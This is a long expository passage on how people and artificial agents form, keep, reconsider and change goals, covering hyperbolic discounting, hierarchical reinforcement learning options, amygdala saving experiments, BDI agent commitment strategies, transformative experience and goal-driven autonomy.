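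The paper on memory tests the proximal view with a chore that an agent must do by Friday and can put off each day, although every delay increases the risk that something will prevent it. Suppose the chore is an unpleasant phone call that takes the student 10 units of effort, and each day's delay adds 6 units to her expected loss on Friday. She discounts both the effort and the loss hyperbolically, with $k = 1$. On Monday, calling immediately counts as 10 and calling tomorrow seems to count as only $10/2 + 6/5 = 6.2$, so she puts it off. On Thursday, waiting another day still seems better, at $10/2 + 6/2 = 8$. Yet on the previous Friday, she would have preferred calling on Monday, at $10/4 = 2.5$, to calling on Tuesday, at $10/5 + 6/8 = 2.75$.

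People can nevertheless plan such tasks and do them early in the week. A defender of the proximal view could say that a person who calls on Monday can't have found calling burdensome, but that would make the theory almost impossible to refute. The defender could also say that the person realizes delay is harmful in the long run and adopts a general policy of acting early, or that she simulates the steps in advance until they form a single chunk. The paper rejects all three explanations. It argues that on the proximal view, memory only supplies facts and values for the present choice, so nothing retains the commitment itself.

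That conclusion seems hasty for the general policy of doing unpleasant things promptly. The policy could have a high stored value because it has worked well before. This would explain a well-practised habit of promptness, but not a resolution that somebody makes once and keeps.

Some accounts combine these views. Carruthers (2025), in *Decision-Making and Goals*, argues that pleasure and displeasure are the common currency of all decisions, but the resulting goals and intentions are real. *Beyond Deliberation* proposes a single system in which intentions filter the options and values guide the choice among those that remain. Combining the views fits the evidence better than either view alone, because people often keep to their plans but often fail to as well.

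### From a career to a muscle

The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie distinguishes three levels of intention, because a long-term intention, such as a student's firm intention to become a doctor, doesn't specify the movements needed to carry it out. A distal intention, such as the student's plan to revise this evening, settles what she will do later and has to fit her other plans. A proximal intention starts the action and adapts it to the situation, so that she reaches for a particular book on her desk. Motor intentions specify the grip, force and speed of her hand, and she corrects these in fractions of a second, largely without being aware of it.

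All three levels can operate at once. *Proximal intentions* describes the middle level as mediating between the other two and gives the example of an expert singer performing Don Giovanni. The singer accepted the part long ago and can't attend to every muscle in his throat, but he can still adjust a phrase when the conductor slows down.

Feedback control explains much about the motor level. Pacherie's scheme describes what each level does, but building an agent also requires a mechanism by which a choice at one level produces choices at the level below.

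### Actions that take many steps

Computer scientists have such a mechanism. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, begin with a traveller who decides to visit a distant city, then whether to fly or drive, then how to get a taxi, and eventually which muscles will lift the telephone receiver. Standard reinforcement learning dealt only with single steps, so they extended the idea of an action to options, the stored routines of the previous section. They write an option's rules for starting, acting and stopping as:

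- an initiation set $I$, the states in which the agent can start the option;
- a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs;
- a termination condition $\beta$, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

A single action counts as an option that lasts one step. Options can also select other options, so "get through medical school" could contain "pass anatomy", which could contain "learn the forearm".

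Garg and Naderian's slides on *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* show these levels on a smaller scale in cooking, from choosing a recipe, to putting ingredients in a pot and stirring, down to moving the wrist. Suppose the student has an option called "boil water". She can start it wherever she has a pot, a tap and a working hob. Its policy is to fill the pot, put it on the hob, turn on the heat and wait. It ends when the water boils or the power fails.

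To choose between options, she needs to know what each is worth. Sutton and colleagues define this as the discounted reward she can expect if she takes the option and then continues with her usual policy $\mu$ for choosing options. If option $o$ starts in state $s$ and ends $k$ steps later in state $s_k$, its value is

$$Q^{\mu}(s,o) = E\big[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k V^{\mu}(s_k)\,\big]$$

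Here $E$ is the expected value, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts each further step. The terms containing $r$ are the rewards she receives while the option runs, and the last term is the value of the situation she is in when it ends.

Suppose each step takes a minute and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.95$. Once the water is boiling, she can cook pasta for ten minutes and receive a reward of 10 in the final minute. The state "water boiling" is therefore worth $0.95^9 \times 10 = 6.30$. Boiling the water also takes ten minutes and brings no reward, so starting to boil it is worth $0.95^{10} \times 6.30 = 3.77$. Making a sandwich takes four minutes and brings a reward of 4, so starting one is worth $0.95^3 \times 4 = 3.43$. Boiling the water is worth more, so she fills the pot.

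This shows how an outcome twenty minutes away can determine what her hand does next. The meal gives value to boiling water, which gives value to the "boil water" option, and that option's policy then selects her movements. Options also reduce the computation. Choosing between two actions every minute for twenty minutes allows $2^{20}$, or about a million, sequences, while choosing between two options at each of two decision points allows four.

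### Letting a routine finish

Suppose after five minutes a housemate offers her a curry worth 8, which will be ready in two minutes. Continuing with the pasta is now worth $0.95^5 \times 6.30 = 4.88$, and the curry is worth $0.95 \times 8 = 7.6$. An agent that always lets an option finish would continue with the pasta. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can do better than it planned by interrupting an option when something else becomes more valuable.

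But an agent that checks this at every step is again deciding from moment to moment, as the proximal view describes. Its options summarize likely futures without committing it to any of them. The standard equation also discounts at a constant rate, so the agent's preferences never reverse just because a smaller reward is getting closer. If the agent discounted hyperbolically, the same freedom to interrupt would let it abandon the larger reward between day 7 and day 8. Options solve much of the problem of computing long plans, but they don't by themselves explain how an agent can keep to a plan under temptation.

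*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to criticize Bratman. It defines planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model of the environment. Since the simulation includes both actions and their outcomes, an agent selects means and ends together. Bratman instead holds that an agent who forms an intention stops deliberating about the end and starts considering the means. The paper's main evidence comes from tasks with several stages, in which people's first choices reflect what will probably be available later.

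That evidence shows that people consider means before they act, but not that they choose their ends in the same process, because participants in tasks such as the two-step task seek money throughout. Cushman and Morris's participants, who chose goals largely from stored values and then planned how to reach them, fit Bratman's account better. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) also gives a computational reason to settle the end first, arguing that reasoning backward from an active goal is more tractable than projecting every possible action forward. The student can search back from Thursday's exam to the forearm in a few steps, but she could never simulate everything she might do before Thursday.

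### Finding useful subgoals

Early work on options required the designer to know something about the task in advance. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the designer either wrote each option's complete policy or supplied a reward function from which the program could learn it. A designer can easily supply "boil water" as a subgoal because cooks already know it is useful. An agent in an unfamiliar environment would have to discover its own subgoals.

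One way to find subgoals is to look for bottlenecks, such as a doorway between two rooms, that the agent must pass through to reach many different places. Other methods give the agent a side task, such as increasing a sensory signal that isn't the reward. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, review methods that use the agent's own experience, recorded data, or large language models, which already contain a lot of knowledge about how to divide tasks into parts. They report that it is still unclear what makes a division good. A poor one can make an agent learn more slowly than it would without subgoals.

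Programs also often define subgoals too narrowly. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) explain in *Going Beyond State-Reaching* that existing methods target every aspect of a situation at once. In the kitchen, the subgoal would be boiling water in the blue pot with the radio on and the window shut, and the agent would need another option if someone opened the window. Eventually the agent has more options than it can handle. Their algorithm picks out a few relevant features for each subgoal, so the agent can reuse its options more widely. Agents using the algorithm explored rapidly in three image-based environments where rewards are rare, including the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

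Even a well-chosen option can be rigid. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of an agent whose ready-made skill for opening doors may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. An agent that can only choose among such skills may never get through. A person would probably jiggle the handle, try another entrance or phone somebody inside. Engineers could give each option its own planner instead of a fixed policy, but this would use some of the computation that options are supposed to save. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience describes a related problem as central and unsolved: how a system can put together a plan for something it has never done.

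### Saving for a larger reward

In *Primate amygdala neurons evaluate the progress of self-defined economic choice sequences*, Grabenhorst, Hernadi and Schultz (2016) tested whether a brain holds a plan over many choices by teaching two monkeys to save. On each trial, a monkey looked at one symbol to save its liquid reward or another to spend it. The "save" symbol indicated the interest rate at which saved reward grew, and spending delivered everything the monkey had accumulated. The monkey could choose how long to save, in sequences of up to nine trials of about 12 seconds each, or just under two minutes in total.

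The symbols swapped sides unpredictably, so the monkey couldn't prepare its eye movements in advance. Nothing on the screen showed how many trials the monkey had completed. In a control task, the experimenters told the monkey when to save and when to spend, in sequences of similar length.

The monkeys generally saved for longer when the interest rate was higher, with a correlation of 0.71. They also released a key faster as a sequence went on, and their reactions sped up more sharply in sequences that turned out to be short. Johnson and Grabenhorst report that reaction times predicted a sequence's final length as early as the first trial, so the monkeys seem to have had some idea from the start of how long they would save.

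Grabenhorst and colleagues recorded 326 neurons in the amygdala, a deep brain structure that researchers have long associated with emotion and reward. In 194 of them (59 per cent), activity changed steadily with the number of trials completed. When the analysis controlled for the planned length and value of the sequence and the current choice, 127 (39 per cent) still tracked progress. The activity built up faster when the monkey was going to stop sooner, and it usually disappeared when the experimenters dictated the choices. Other neurons reflected the plan itself several trials before the end. Johnson and Grabenhorst describe 92 neurons that signalled the length of the planned sequence and 93 that signalled its subjective value.

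People show similar activity. In *Neural Basis for Economic Saving Strategies in Human Amygdala-Prefrontal Reward Circuits*, Zangemeister, Grabenhorst and Schultz (2016) scanned volunteers' brains as they saved up milkshakes in a version of the task described by Johnson and Grabenhorst. Amygdala activity before the first choice predicted the volunteers' saving plans up to two minutes before they reached their goal.

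These results are good evidence that brains represent a plan and track progress through it without an external cue. They don't establish that these neurons keep the animal to its plan, though the progress signal weakened on trials when a monkey made an error. They also don't settle the dispute about intentions. A monkey with stable values might decide afresh on every trial to save, and correctly predict when it would stop, without being committed to saving for that long. To test this, experimenters could unexpectedly make spending more attractive halfway through a sequence. A monkey that chose purely by current value would switch as soon as spending was worth more, while a committed one would tend to keep saving.

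### One engaged goal at a time

A goal may be able to control behaviour directly for no more than about two minutes. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience proposes, as part of the Rubicon theory, that only one goal is engaged at a time and that it governs an inner loop of behaviour lasting seconds to minutes. Long-term goals belong to an outer loop, where they provide context for choosing the next short goal but don't guide actions directly.

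On this account, engagement should last only long enough to produce a result the person can check, because committing to one goal keeps her from taking up a better one. A student can engage with "label the muscles in this diagram" but not with "become a doctor". When she starts on the diagram, her larger plans also become more active, so each small step gives them some support.

The evidence for this claim is indirect. Rodents work in bursts separated by pauses, and people drift in and out of focus during a task more often than they realize. Pigeons, however, don't show the same pattern in laboratory tasks. We would expect bursts of activity if engagement is brief, but fatigue or distraction could also produce them. The bursts also don't rule out that a long-term goal directly influences behavior between them.

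If the claim is right, the student's ambition can affect her evening only by influencing a series of small choices. That makes it vulnerable, because it would have to outweigh her preference for quick and easy goals again each time she finished a diagram.

Researchers don't yet know how a long-term commitment, such as a career plan, constrains choices at the levels below it, such as how to spend an evening. The commitment might add value to the subgoals that serve it, in which case a large enough temptation would outweigh it. It might instead keep competing options out of consideration, which would work only until something made the person consider them anyway. Or it might link an action to a cue, as when a student decides that if it is seven o'clock, she will open her book. Psychologists call this an implementation intention, and it would help only when the cue appeared and she noticed it.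 These mechanisms could also work together, or the mechanism that links a career plan to an evening's plan could differ from the one that links the evening's plan to a movement.

At the lowest step, the student can put her intention to get the book into words, but her motor system needs something that specifies joint angles and forces. Philosophers use the term "interface problem" for the question of how the two fit together.

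Long-term plans have to constrain daily action loosely. If a student's plan to become a doctor fixed what she did every evening, it would fail the first time she caught flu. But it has to commit her to studying on some evenings, or she could sincerely keep the intention for a year without opening a book. The options framework doesn't explain how people find a workable degree of commitment between these extremes, because the designer decides whether a routine must run until it ends or can stop at any time.

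The plan may also change while she isn't thinking about it. *Beyond Deliberation* argues that intentions must be stored in memory, and that memories tend to lose detail and become more abstract. A commitment to one job could gradually become a commitment to a certain kind of career, and a similar job elsewhere that she once ruled out would then become acceptable. She would be acting under a different constraint without having decided to change it. The saving experiments are far too short to detect this, because they give a plan less than two minutes to change.

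## When goals are reconsidered, dropped or replaced

A medical student could change course for several reasons. She might be failing and see that physiotherapy would give her most of what she wanted from medicine. She might get a job offer and have to decide whether to consider it. Or she might come to care less about treating patients and much more about research. The standard she uses to compare careers has changed only in the last case, so that case needs a different kind of explanation.

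### Leaving when returns fall

Ecologists have an exact rule for a simpler case. A bird eating berries gets fewer each minute as it empties the bush, and flying to the next bush takes time. According to Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem of 1976, the bird does best if it leaves when its current rate of return falls to its long-run average, with flying time included. Suppose all bushes are alike and each flight takes four minutes:

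| Minutes at the bush | Berries in the latest minute | Total berries | Average per minute, including the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 24 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 28 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 3.3 |

The bird should stay four minutes. The fourth minute brings 4 berries, more than the average of 3.5 a minute, but the fifth would bring only 2. If the flight took two minutes, the best average would be 4.8 berries a minute, and the bird should leave after three minutes.

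This rule takes little computation, because a single number represents all the other bushes. The bird can correct that number slightly after each minute, much as a model-free learner corrects a stored value. People seem to do something similar. In *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task* (2015), Constantino and Daw had volunteers pick apples in a virtual orchard where each tree yielded less with every harvest. The volunteers left trees sooner in richer orchards, as the theorem predicts, but they tended to stay too long, as players did in the fishing-net game.

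Most human goals don't bring rewards continuously. A medical student may earn nothing for years, so if she applied the rule literally, she would leave on the first day. She could instead divide the reward by the time she still needs. An essay worth 12 that needs three more hours yields 4 an hour, so if her evenings usually yield 3 an hour, she should finish it. If she discovers that it needs six more hours, it yields only 2 an hour and she should do something else. The hours she has already spent don't affect the calculation. Even this version is shaky for a career, because she will have two or three at most and so has no long-run average to compare it with.

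### Giving up the unattainable

People often keep pursuing a goal after it has become impossible, even though further effort will bring no return and they would drop the goal under any sensible threshold rule. Holton and colleagues mention runners who finish races despite bad injuries.

The psychologist Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues study goal disengagement, the withdrawal of both effort and commitment from a goal. They measure it separately from re-engagement, or taking up a new goal. In a 2003 publication, they found that people who said they disengaged and re-engaged more easily also tended to report greater well-being. *You've Gotta Know When to Fold 'Em* (Miller and Wrosch, 2007) followed 90 adolescents for a year. Those who had difficulty giving up unattainable goals showed rising levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation.

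These are correlations, and the questionnaires measure how easily people usually let go, not whether they were right to. Causation could also run the other way, since people in good spirits may find it easier to let go. But low mood may help too, since Wrosch and Miller later found that adolescents with more depressive symptoms went on to become better at disengaging. A 2020 meta-analysis by Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath found only a small average association between disengagement and quality of life, and a larger one for re-engagement. That would make sense if giving up a goal mainly frees time and attention, and most of the benefit depends on how the person uses them.

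Giving up also has drawbacks. A student who leaves medicine and takes up nothing else loses the goal that organized her week. Someone who gives up easily will also abandon some goals she could have reached. It is hard to learn from experience when to quit, because people who persist too long eventually see that they failed, but those who quit too early rarely find out that they would have succeeded.

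### Reopening a settled question

A person also has to decide when to apply a rule for leaving, because applying it takes time. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes this problem for a program that decides the order in which aircraft land. The wind can change while the program is still calculating, or after it has chosen an order. Neither classical decision theory nor an ordinary computer program handles this acceptably. Classical decision theory requires a new choice whenever the situation changes, and it may change again during the calculation. An ordinary program, once started, runs to the end even if the chosen order has stopped making sense.

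The philosopher Richard Holton (not Eleanor Holton, who led the fishing-net study) argues that it can be rational to refuse to reopen a question. His argument, developed most fully in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), concerns resolutions, which are intentions people form to hold out against desires they expect to have later. On Sunday the student resolves to revise every evening, and on Wednesday a friend invites her out. If she reconsiders then, Holton thinks, the temptation will probably change her judgement as well as pull against it, so that the exam starts to seem less important and her preparation more adequate. Her judgement on Wednesday is therefore less trustworthy than her judgement on Sunday, and she will do better over time if she has a habit of not reconsidering a resolution when she faces the temptation it was meant to resist. If the habit is reasonable, it is rational for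 her to act on it.

Holton accepts the odd consequence that it may be rational for her not to reconsider, even though it would be rational to go out if she did. The habit should still lead her to reconsider if the exam is cancelled or the friend is in trouble. She can also remind herself of her reasons for staying in without asking again whether they are good enough. Hyperbolic discounting is one reason to expect shifts like Wednesday's. Holton and colleagues suggest testing whether people deliberately choose goals at times when they are thinking well.

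If her friend argues well and the student does reconsider, Holton's defence of not reconsidering gives her no reason to stay in. The defence also faces an old objection to following rules for the sake of their results, that it seems foolish to follow a rule when you can see that breaking it would be better. Holton has a fair answer in cases of temptation, since the student would have to reconsider to see this, and she would be doing so when her judgement is least reliable. The answer is weaker for someone whose judgement is clear and who has a better option.

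John Broome's account of rationality gives stability a much smaller role. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), he explains how intentions settle things mostly by what rationality requires of a person at each moment. The only requirement he adds over time is that a person not simply forget an intention. This leaves a gap when neither of two options is better and they are too different to call equal. Suppose medicine and law are like this for the student. She picks medicine, switches to law in the spring, and goes back to medicine in the autumn. She never chooses the worse option at any given moment, but she never qualifies in either. Her mistake seems to lie in the sequence of choices, which is a reason to think that rationality places some limit on how freely people reopen their choices.

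Bratman also judges much of people's reconsidering by whether the habits behind it generally serve them well. But he conjectures that applying this test consistently may suit an AI planner better than it suits reflective people. This is plausible because a designer can choose a machine's habits and measure their results over thousands of runs, and the machine need not feel foolish when a good habit leads to a bad result on one occasion.

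### The belief-desire-intention architecture

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned Bratman's planning theory into a software design. Programs of this type, called BDI agents, store beliefs, desires and intentions separately. The design also includes a library of recipes, which are plans the agent knows about but hasn't adopted.

New options come from two processes. Suppose a student intends to be at a tutorial at one o'clock. A means-end reasoner looks for ways to carry out her existing plans and proposes taking the bus or her bicycle. An opportunity analyser responds to changes in the world and proposes a free lunch across town at the same hour. A compatibility filter then removes options that conflict with her existing plans, including the lunch, so she deliberates only about the bus and the bicycle.

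A filter like this could make her miss something important, so the design adds a filter override, a set of conditions under which she considers an incompatible option anyway. If a hospital offers her an interview at one o'clock, the override leads her to weigh the interview against the tutorial. She may still choose the tutorial.

Both filtering steps have to be much cheaper than deliberation, or she might as well deliberate about everything. Cheap checks make mistakes, and an option that conflicts with the plan can turn out in four ways:

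| Does it trigger the override? | Would deliberation favour it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | she changes to a better plan |
| yes | no | she deliberates for nothing |
| no | no | she saves the effort |
| no | yes | she misses an opportunity |

Even a missed opportunity isn't always a mistake, since deliberation takes time the agent could use for something else. Bratman and colleagues didn't specify which conditions should trigger the override. They said only that the agent shouldn't be so sensitive that its plans stop limiting its deliberation, or so insensitive that it ignores significant surprises.

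Rao and Georgeff wrote the cycle as a short program that repeats the following steps:

1. Read the queue of recent events and generate options.
2. Deliberate, and select some of the options.
3. Add these to the agent's intentions.
4. Carry out an action, if an intention calls for one now.
5. Collect any new events.
6. Drop desires and intentions that the agent has satisfied or that have become impossible.

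Rao and Georgeff also distinguished agents by what makes them give up an intention. A blindly committed agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops an intention when they require it. An open-minded agent will also drop an intention because its desires have changed. If every medical school rejected the student, she would carry on if she were blindly committed, but stop if she were single-minded or open-minded. If she lost interest in medicine, she would stop only if she were open-minded. Rao and Georgeff didn't recommend any one of these for all purposes, and left the choice to whoever builds the system.

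Their air-traffic program, OASIS, had up to seventy or eighty agents, one for each arriving aircraft and several more for jobs such as modelling the wind. The agent responsible for the landing order was single-minded, meaning that it kept its chosen order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could no longer arrive on time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still meet its slot, the agent kept the order, although a strict decision theorist would have recalculated. By 1995 OASIS was running in trials at Sydney airport on live radar data, alongside the existing system.

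More than thirty years ago, engineers had a working specification for how agents reconsider goals. This counts against the claim, part of the barrier argument, that nobody can specify how to revise a goal. But in OASIS, people had decided in advance which goals the agents should have and how firmly the agents should stick to them.

### Bold and cautious agents

How firmly an agent should stick to its plans is partly an empirical question. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated world for studying it. A robot moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear over time. Their robot reconsidered its target when a new hole was worth more than the current one by a set number of points. Experimenters can vary how fast the world changes and how readily the robot reconsiders.

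In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) made their agents reconsider their goals at fixed intervals. A cautious agent reconsidered at every step, a bold one only after finishing its current plan, and a third kind after a set number of steps. Bold agents did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering good decisions, while cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

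In later experiments, reported in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge ran agents on a grid 20 squares wide for 15,000 time steps, with 25 trials for each condition. They varied the rate of change from 1 to 80 and made each new plan take 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a rate of about 28, and the cautious agent did better beyond it. The bold agent could win because both agents simply headed for the closest hole, which isn't always the best choice. A perfect planner could not lose by replanning if it took no time. When each plan took four steps, the cautious agent's performance fell most, as expected, since it spent four steps planning for every step it moved.

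Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* tested commitment in a more complicated Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and could score more by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. It compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed one at every rate. The gap was largest at moderate rates, and at the slowest and fastest rates it was small enough to be due to chance. In a slow world, there is usually time to think about everything. In a very fast one, both agents scored badly, because taking time to think and missing an opportunity both lower the score.

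Kinny and Georgeff found rates of environmental change at which cautious agents did better than bold ones, but Pollack found none. The time that thinking takes probably explains much of the difference, because the cautious agent's advantage in Schut and Wooldridge's experiments was clearest when planning took no time. Pollack's committed agents also filtered their options but could still respond to important ones, whereas a bold agent ignores everything until it has finished its plan.

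### Letting the agent set its own policy

In all these cases the designer fixed the agent's level of commitment in advance. Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that decides at each step whether to reconsider. It carries on towards its hole as long as

$$\text{distance to the intended hole} < \frac{\text{average distance to a square on the grid}}{\text{estimated number of new holes}}$$

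The agent divides the average distance by the number of new holes, and reconsiders if the result is less than the distance to its current hole. If that hole is 6 steps away and the average distance is 10, the agent keeps going when one new hole appears (10 / 1 = 10) but reconsiders when two appear (10 / 2 = 5). When planning took no time, this agent beat both the bold and the cautious agents at every rate of change. When planning took a long time, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves.

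The adaptive agent also became less committed as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can happen in the world while the agent works out a long plan, so the plan goes out of date sooner. This complicates the idea that people should commit more strongly when thinking takes more effort. The extra effort is a reason to think less, but slow thinking also produces plans that need revising sooner.

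The agent's designers had to tell it roughly how often holes appear. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), Cariani objects that the agent's formula is also rather arbitrary. For example, it doesn't account for how many points the holes are worth or how close the new ones are.

Cariani returns to the filter override and asks what could trigger it in any task, not only in Tileworld. An obvious answer is to reopen the question whenever a new option is much more desirable overall than the current plan. But working out how desirable something is overall is most of what deliberation does, so this check would save almost nothing. He proposes that the agent look instead at separate factors that affect desirability and that it can know at little or no cost. It reopens the question if the new option is much better on at least one of them:

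$$d_i(\text{alternative}) - d_i(\text{current}) > \tau_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the option's score on factor $i$, and $\tau_i$ is the threshold for that factor. An agent heading for a 5-point hole sees a 7-point hole appear. The difference is 2, so it reconsiders if its threshold for points is below 2. It compares the new hole only with its current answer to the question of where to go next. Similarly, the student can't easily judge how good a job offer would be for her life as a whole, but she can see at once that it pays twice as much.

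This rule is more general than one about points and takes less computation than a full comparison. Cariani doesn't test it in simulation, though he calls for such tests. The rule would miss an option that is slightly better on every factor, even if the small advantages added up to a large one. A hole worth a huge number of points at the far end of an enormous grid would also keep triggering the override, however often the agent deliberated and rejected it.

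The proposal also fits badly with Richard Holton's advice. A film is much more enjoyable than anatomy, and the student knows this without effort. If enjoyment this evening is one of her factors, following the rule will lead her to reopen the question she resolved to keep closed. She could set a very high threshold for enjoyment, but she would then have to know which factors tend to mislead her. Tileworld agents don't face this problem because nothing tempts them, and their judgement of a hole doesn't get worse as they approach it.

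### When values change

So far the student has judged her options by the same values. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this isn't possible for some choices. An experience may teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way, as when someone who has never tasted a durian tries one. It may also change what she cares about most. Becoming a parent often does both, and Paul thinks this undermines the usual way of deciding whether to have a child.

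A person normally imagines what each option would be like for her, decides how much she would value it, and picks the best. Before she has a child, she can't know what having her own child will be like, so she can't value that outcome this way. Even if she could, she would have to decide whether to use her present values or the ones she would have as a parent. She might treasure quiet evenings now but not miss them once she has a child. Paul suggests that she can instead choose based on whether she wants to discover what this new life would be like and who she would become.

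Richard Pettigrew replies that decision theory can handle both problems. If the student doesn't know how much she would value being a doctor, she can treat this as ordinary uncertainty and ask people who have made the same choice. For the conflict between present and future values, his *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a weighted average of the two. Suppose she now values a career in law at 6 and one in medicine at 4. If she trains as a lawyer, she will come to value law at 7, and if she trains as a doctor, she will come to value medicine at 9. With a weight of $\beta$ on her future values and $1-\beta$ on her present ones,

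$$\text{law} = 6(1-\beta) + 7\beta = 6 + \beta, \qquad \text{medicine} = 4(1-\beta) + 9\beta = 4 + 5\beta$$

Law is better if $\beta$ is below 0.5, and medicine is better if it is above. This comparison assumes that a 9 means the same for her future self as for her present self, and it doesn't determine what $\beta$ should be. Paul would add that a person who chooses her life from other people's reports has stopped choosing from her own point of view. That seems a loss to some people, but it doesn't show that the choice is irrational, and patients rely on such reports whenever they agree to an unfamiliar operation.

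Agnes Callard thinks that focusing on a single decision misdescribes how most values change. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes a long process in which a person works at coming to care about something. Someone might take a music class because she suspects classical music is worth loving, though it still bores her. She can't yet give a music lover's reason for listening. She acts partly for the credit and the treats she allows herself afterwards, but she regards those reasons as inadequate and hopes to outgrow them. Callard calls her reason for taking the class proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. The medical student could come to care about research in the same way, starting with a placement she took mainly for her CV.

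Ordinary learning can explain some apparent changes in values. The student may always have wanted worthwhile work, and the placement may simply have taught her that research is worthwhile, so that she gained a belief rather than a new value. But teaching or engineering would satisfy a general wish for worthwhile work equally well, so that wish doesn't explain why someone who has come to love research would feel a loss if she had to switch. People also acquire many values without aspiring to them, for example by copying friends or falling in love, so Callard's account covers only the changes that people work at.

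### What a fixed reward function leaves out

Reinforcement learning can easily represent a change in what an agent currently seeks. Under the drive formula, for example, an animal seeks food when hungry and water when thirsty, but the formula stays the same. The student who discovers that she hates hospitals is a similar case if she has only lowered her estimate of how well a medical career will score. Both learning rules revise such estimates after every experience, but neither revises the reward function.

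To represent a change in values, a model needs a reward function $r_w$ that depends on the agent's present values $w$, and a rule $U$ for how experience $e$ changes them:

$$w_{t+1} = U(w_t, e_t)$$

A programmer could represent changing values with a single fixed function by counting the agent's values as part of its situation. The function might assign 9 to being a doctor who loves medicine and 4 to being a doctor who doesn't. But an agent that maximized this total would have a reason to change its own values whenever that raised the score. If it could come to love counting cars, it would have a reason to do so, because counting cars is easy to do all day. An agent that judged everything by its present values would have the opposite fault. If it preferred law, it would avoid medical school partly because going there would lead it to stop choosing law. Most people don't consistently behave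 like either agent.

So the model needs both a rule for how values change and a rule for which values to use in judging the change. Some formal models now include both. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), the economists Bernheim, Braghieri, Martínez-Marquina and Zuckerman let people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A trait called mindset flexibility sets how much weight a person gives to the worldview she expects to have relative to her current one, much like $\beta$ in Pettigrew's average.

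These models suit someone who can list the values she might come to have and say roughly how she would then rate her life. Callard's music student can't do this because she is still learning what classical music is worth to the people who love it. A programmer can still write a rule that changes an agent's values in response to experience, even if no one knows what values the agent will end up with. It is much harder to write a rule that distinguishes growing into better values from drifting into merely different ones, and there is no generally accepted formal model of that difference.

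## Machines that generate their own goals

### Motives that compete for attention

A program that revises and drops goals still needs a source of new ones. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, started from the observation that people have several independent sources of motivation, so their goals don't all derive from a single top-level goal. They then designed a robot nursemaid that works in a similar way and looks after robot babies. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of battery, become ill, or start hitting each other if too many share a space. Simple robot nannies report problems and carry the babies around.

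The nursemaid would receive more reports than it could think about, so each new goal has to pass a quick test first. Suppose a nanny reports a baby near a ditch. The report produces the goal of moving the baby and a rough estimate of how important and urgent that goal is. Beaudoin and Sloman call this estimate the goal's insistence. The nursemaid considers the goal only when its insistence exceeds a threshold, which can rise while the nursemaid deals with something serious. This test differs from the filter in a BDI agent, which removes options that conflict with existing plans.

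Goals that pass may then need a proper assessment, including of how delay would affect them. Someone who wants to catch the five o'clock train will miss it if they arrive later, but a student with a late essay may lose five marks a day. Beaudoin and Sloman also doubted that one scale could rank all of a person's goals. They argued that if goals such as health and friendship had a common measure, people would never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as they sometimes do.

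Beaudoin was still writing the program in 1991, so the paper presents a design, not results. The nursemaid's motives all serve a job its designers chose. It could form a goal that nobody had foreseen in detail, such as moving a particular baby away from a particular ditch, but not a goal unrelated to running the nursery.

### Goals prompted by surprises

Researchers now call this field goal reasoning. Jackson (2021), in *Toward Human-Level Goal Reasoning With A Natural Language of Thought*, quotes a definition of it as an agent's ability to "reason about, formulate, select, and manage" its goals. One version, goal-driven autonomy, creates a goal when events don't match what the agent expected. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced it with a program called ARTUE, which controls a simulated ship. In one scenario the ship is identifying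 nearby vessels when a hidden submarine attacks. ARTUE responds in four steps:

1. It compares what it observes with what it expected, and finds an attack that it didn't predict.
2. It looks for a cause and infers that there is a submarine nearby.
3. It forms a new goal, which is to find and destroy the submarine.
4. It ranks this goal against the goals it already has.

McKenney and Ruml (2023) point out in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* that programmers wrote much of this in advance. Rules specific to the simulation link each explanation to a new goal, and fixed intensity levels determine the ranking. In another scenario, the ship is carrying cargo when a storm begins, and ARTUE adds the goal of rescuing the crew of a sinking ship. Without a rule about sinking ships, ARTUE could have explained the event correctly and still continued its delivery.

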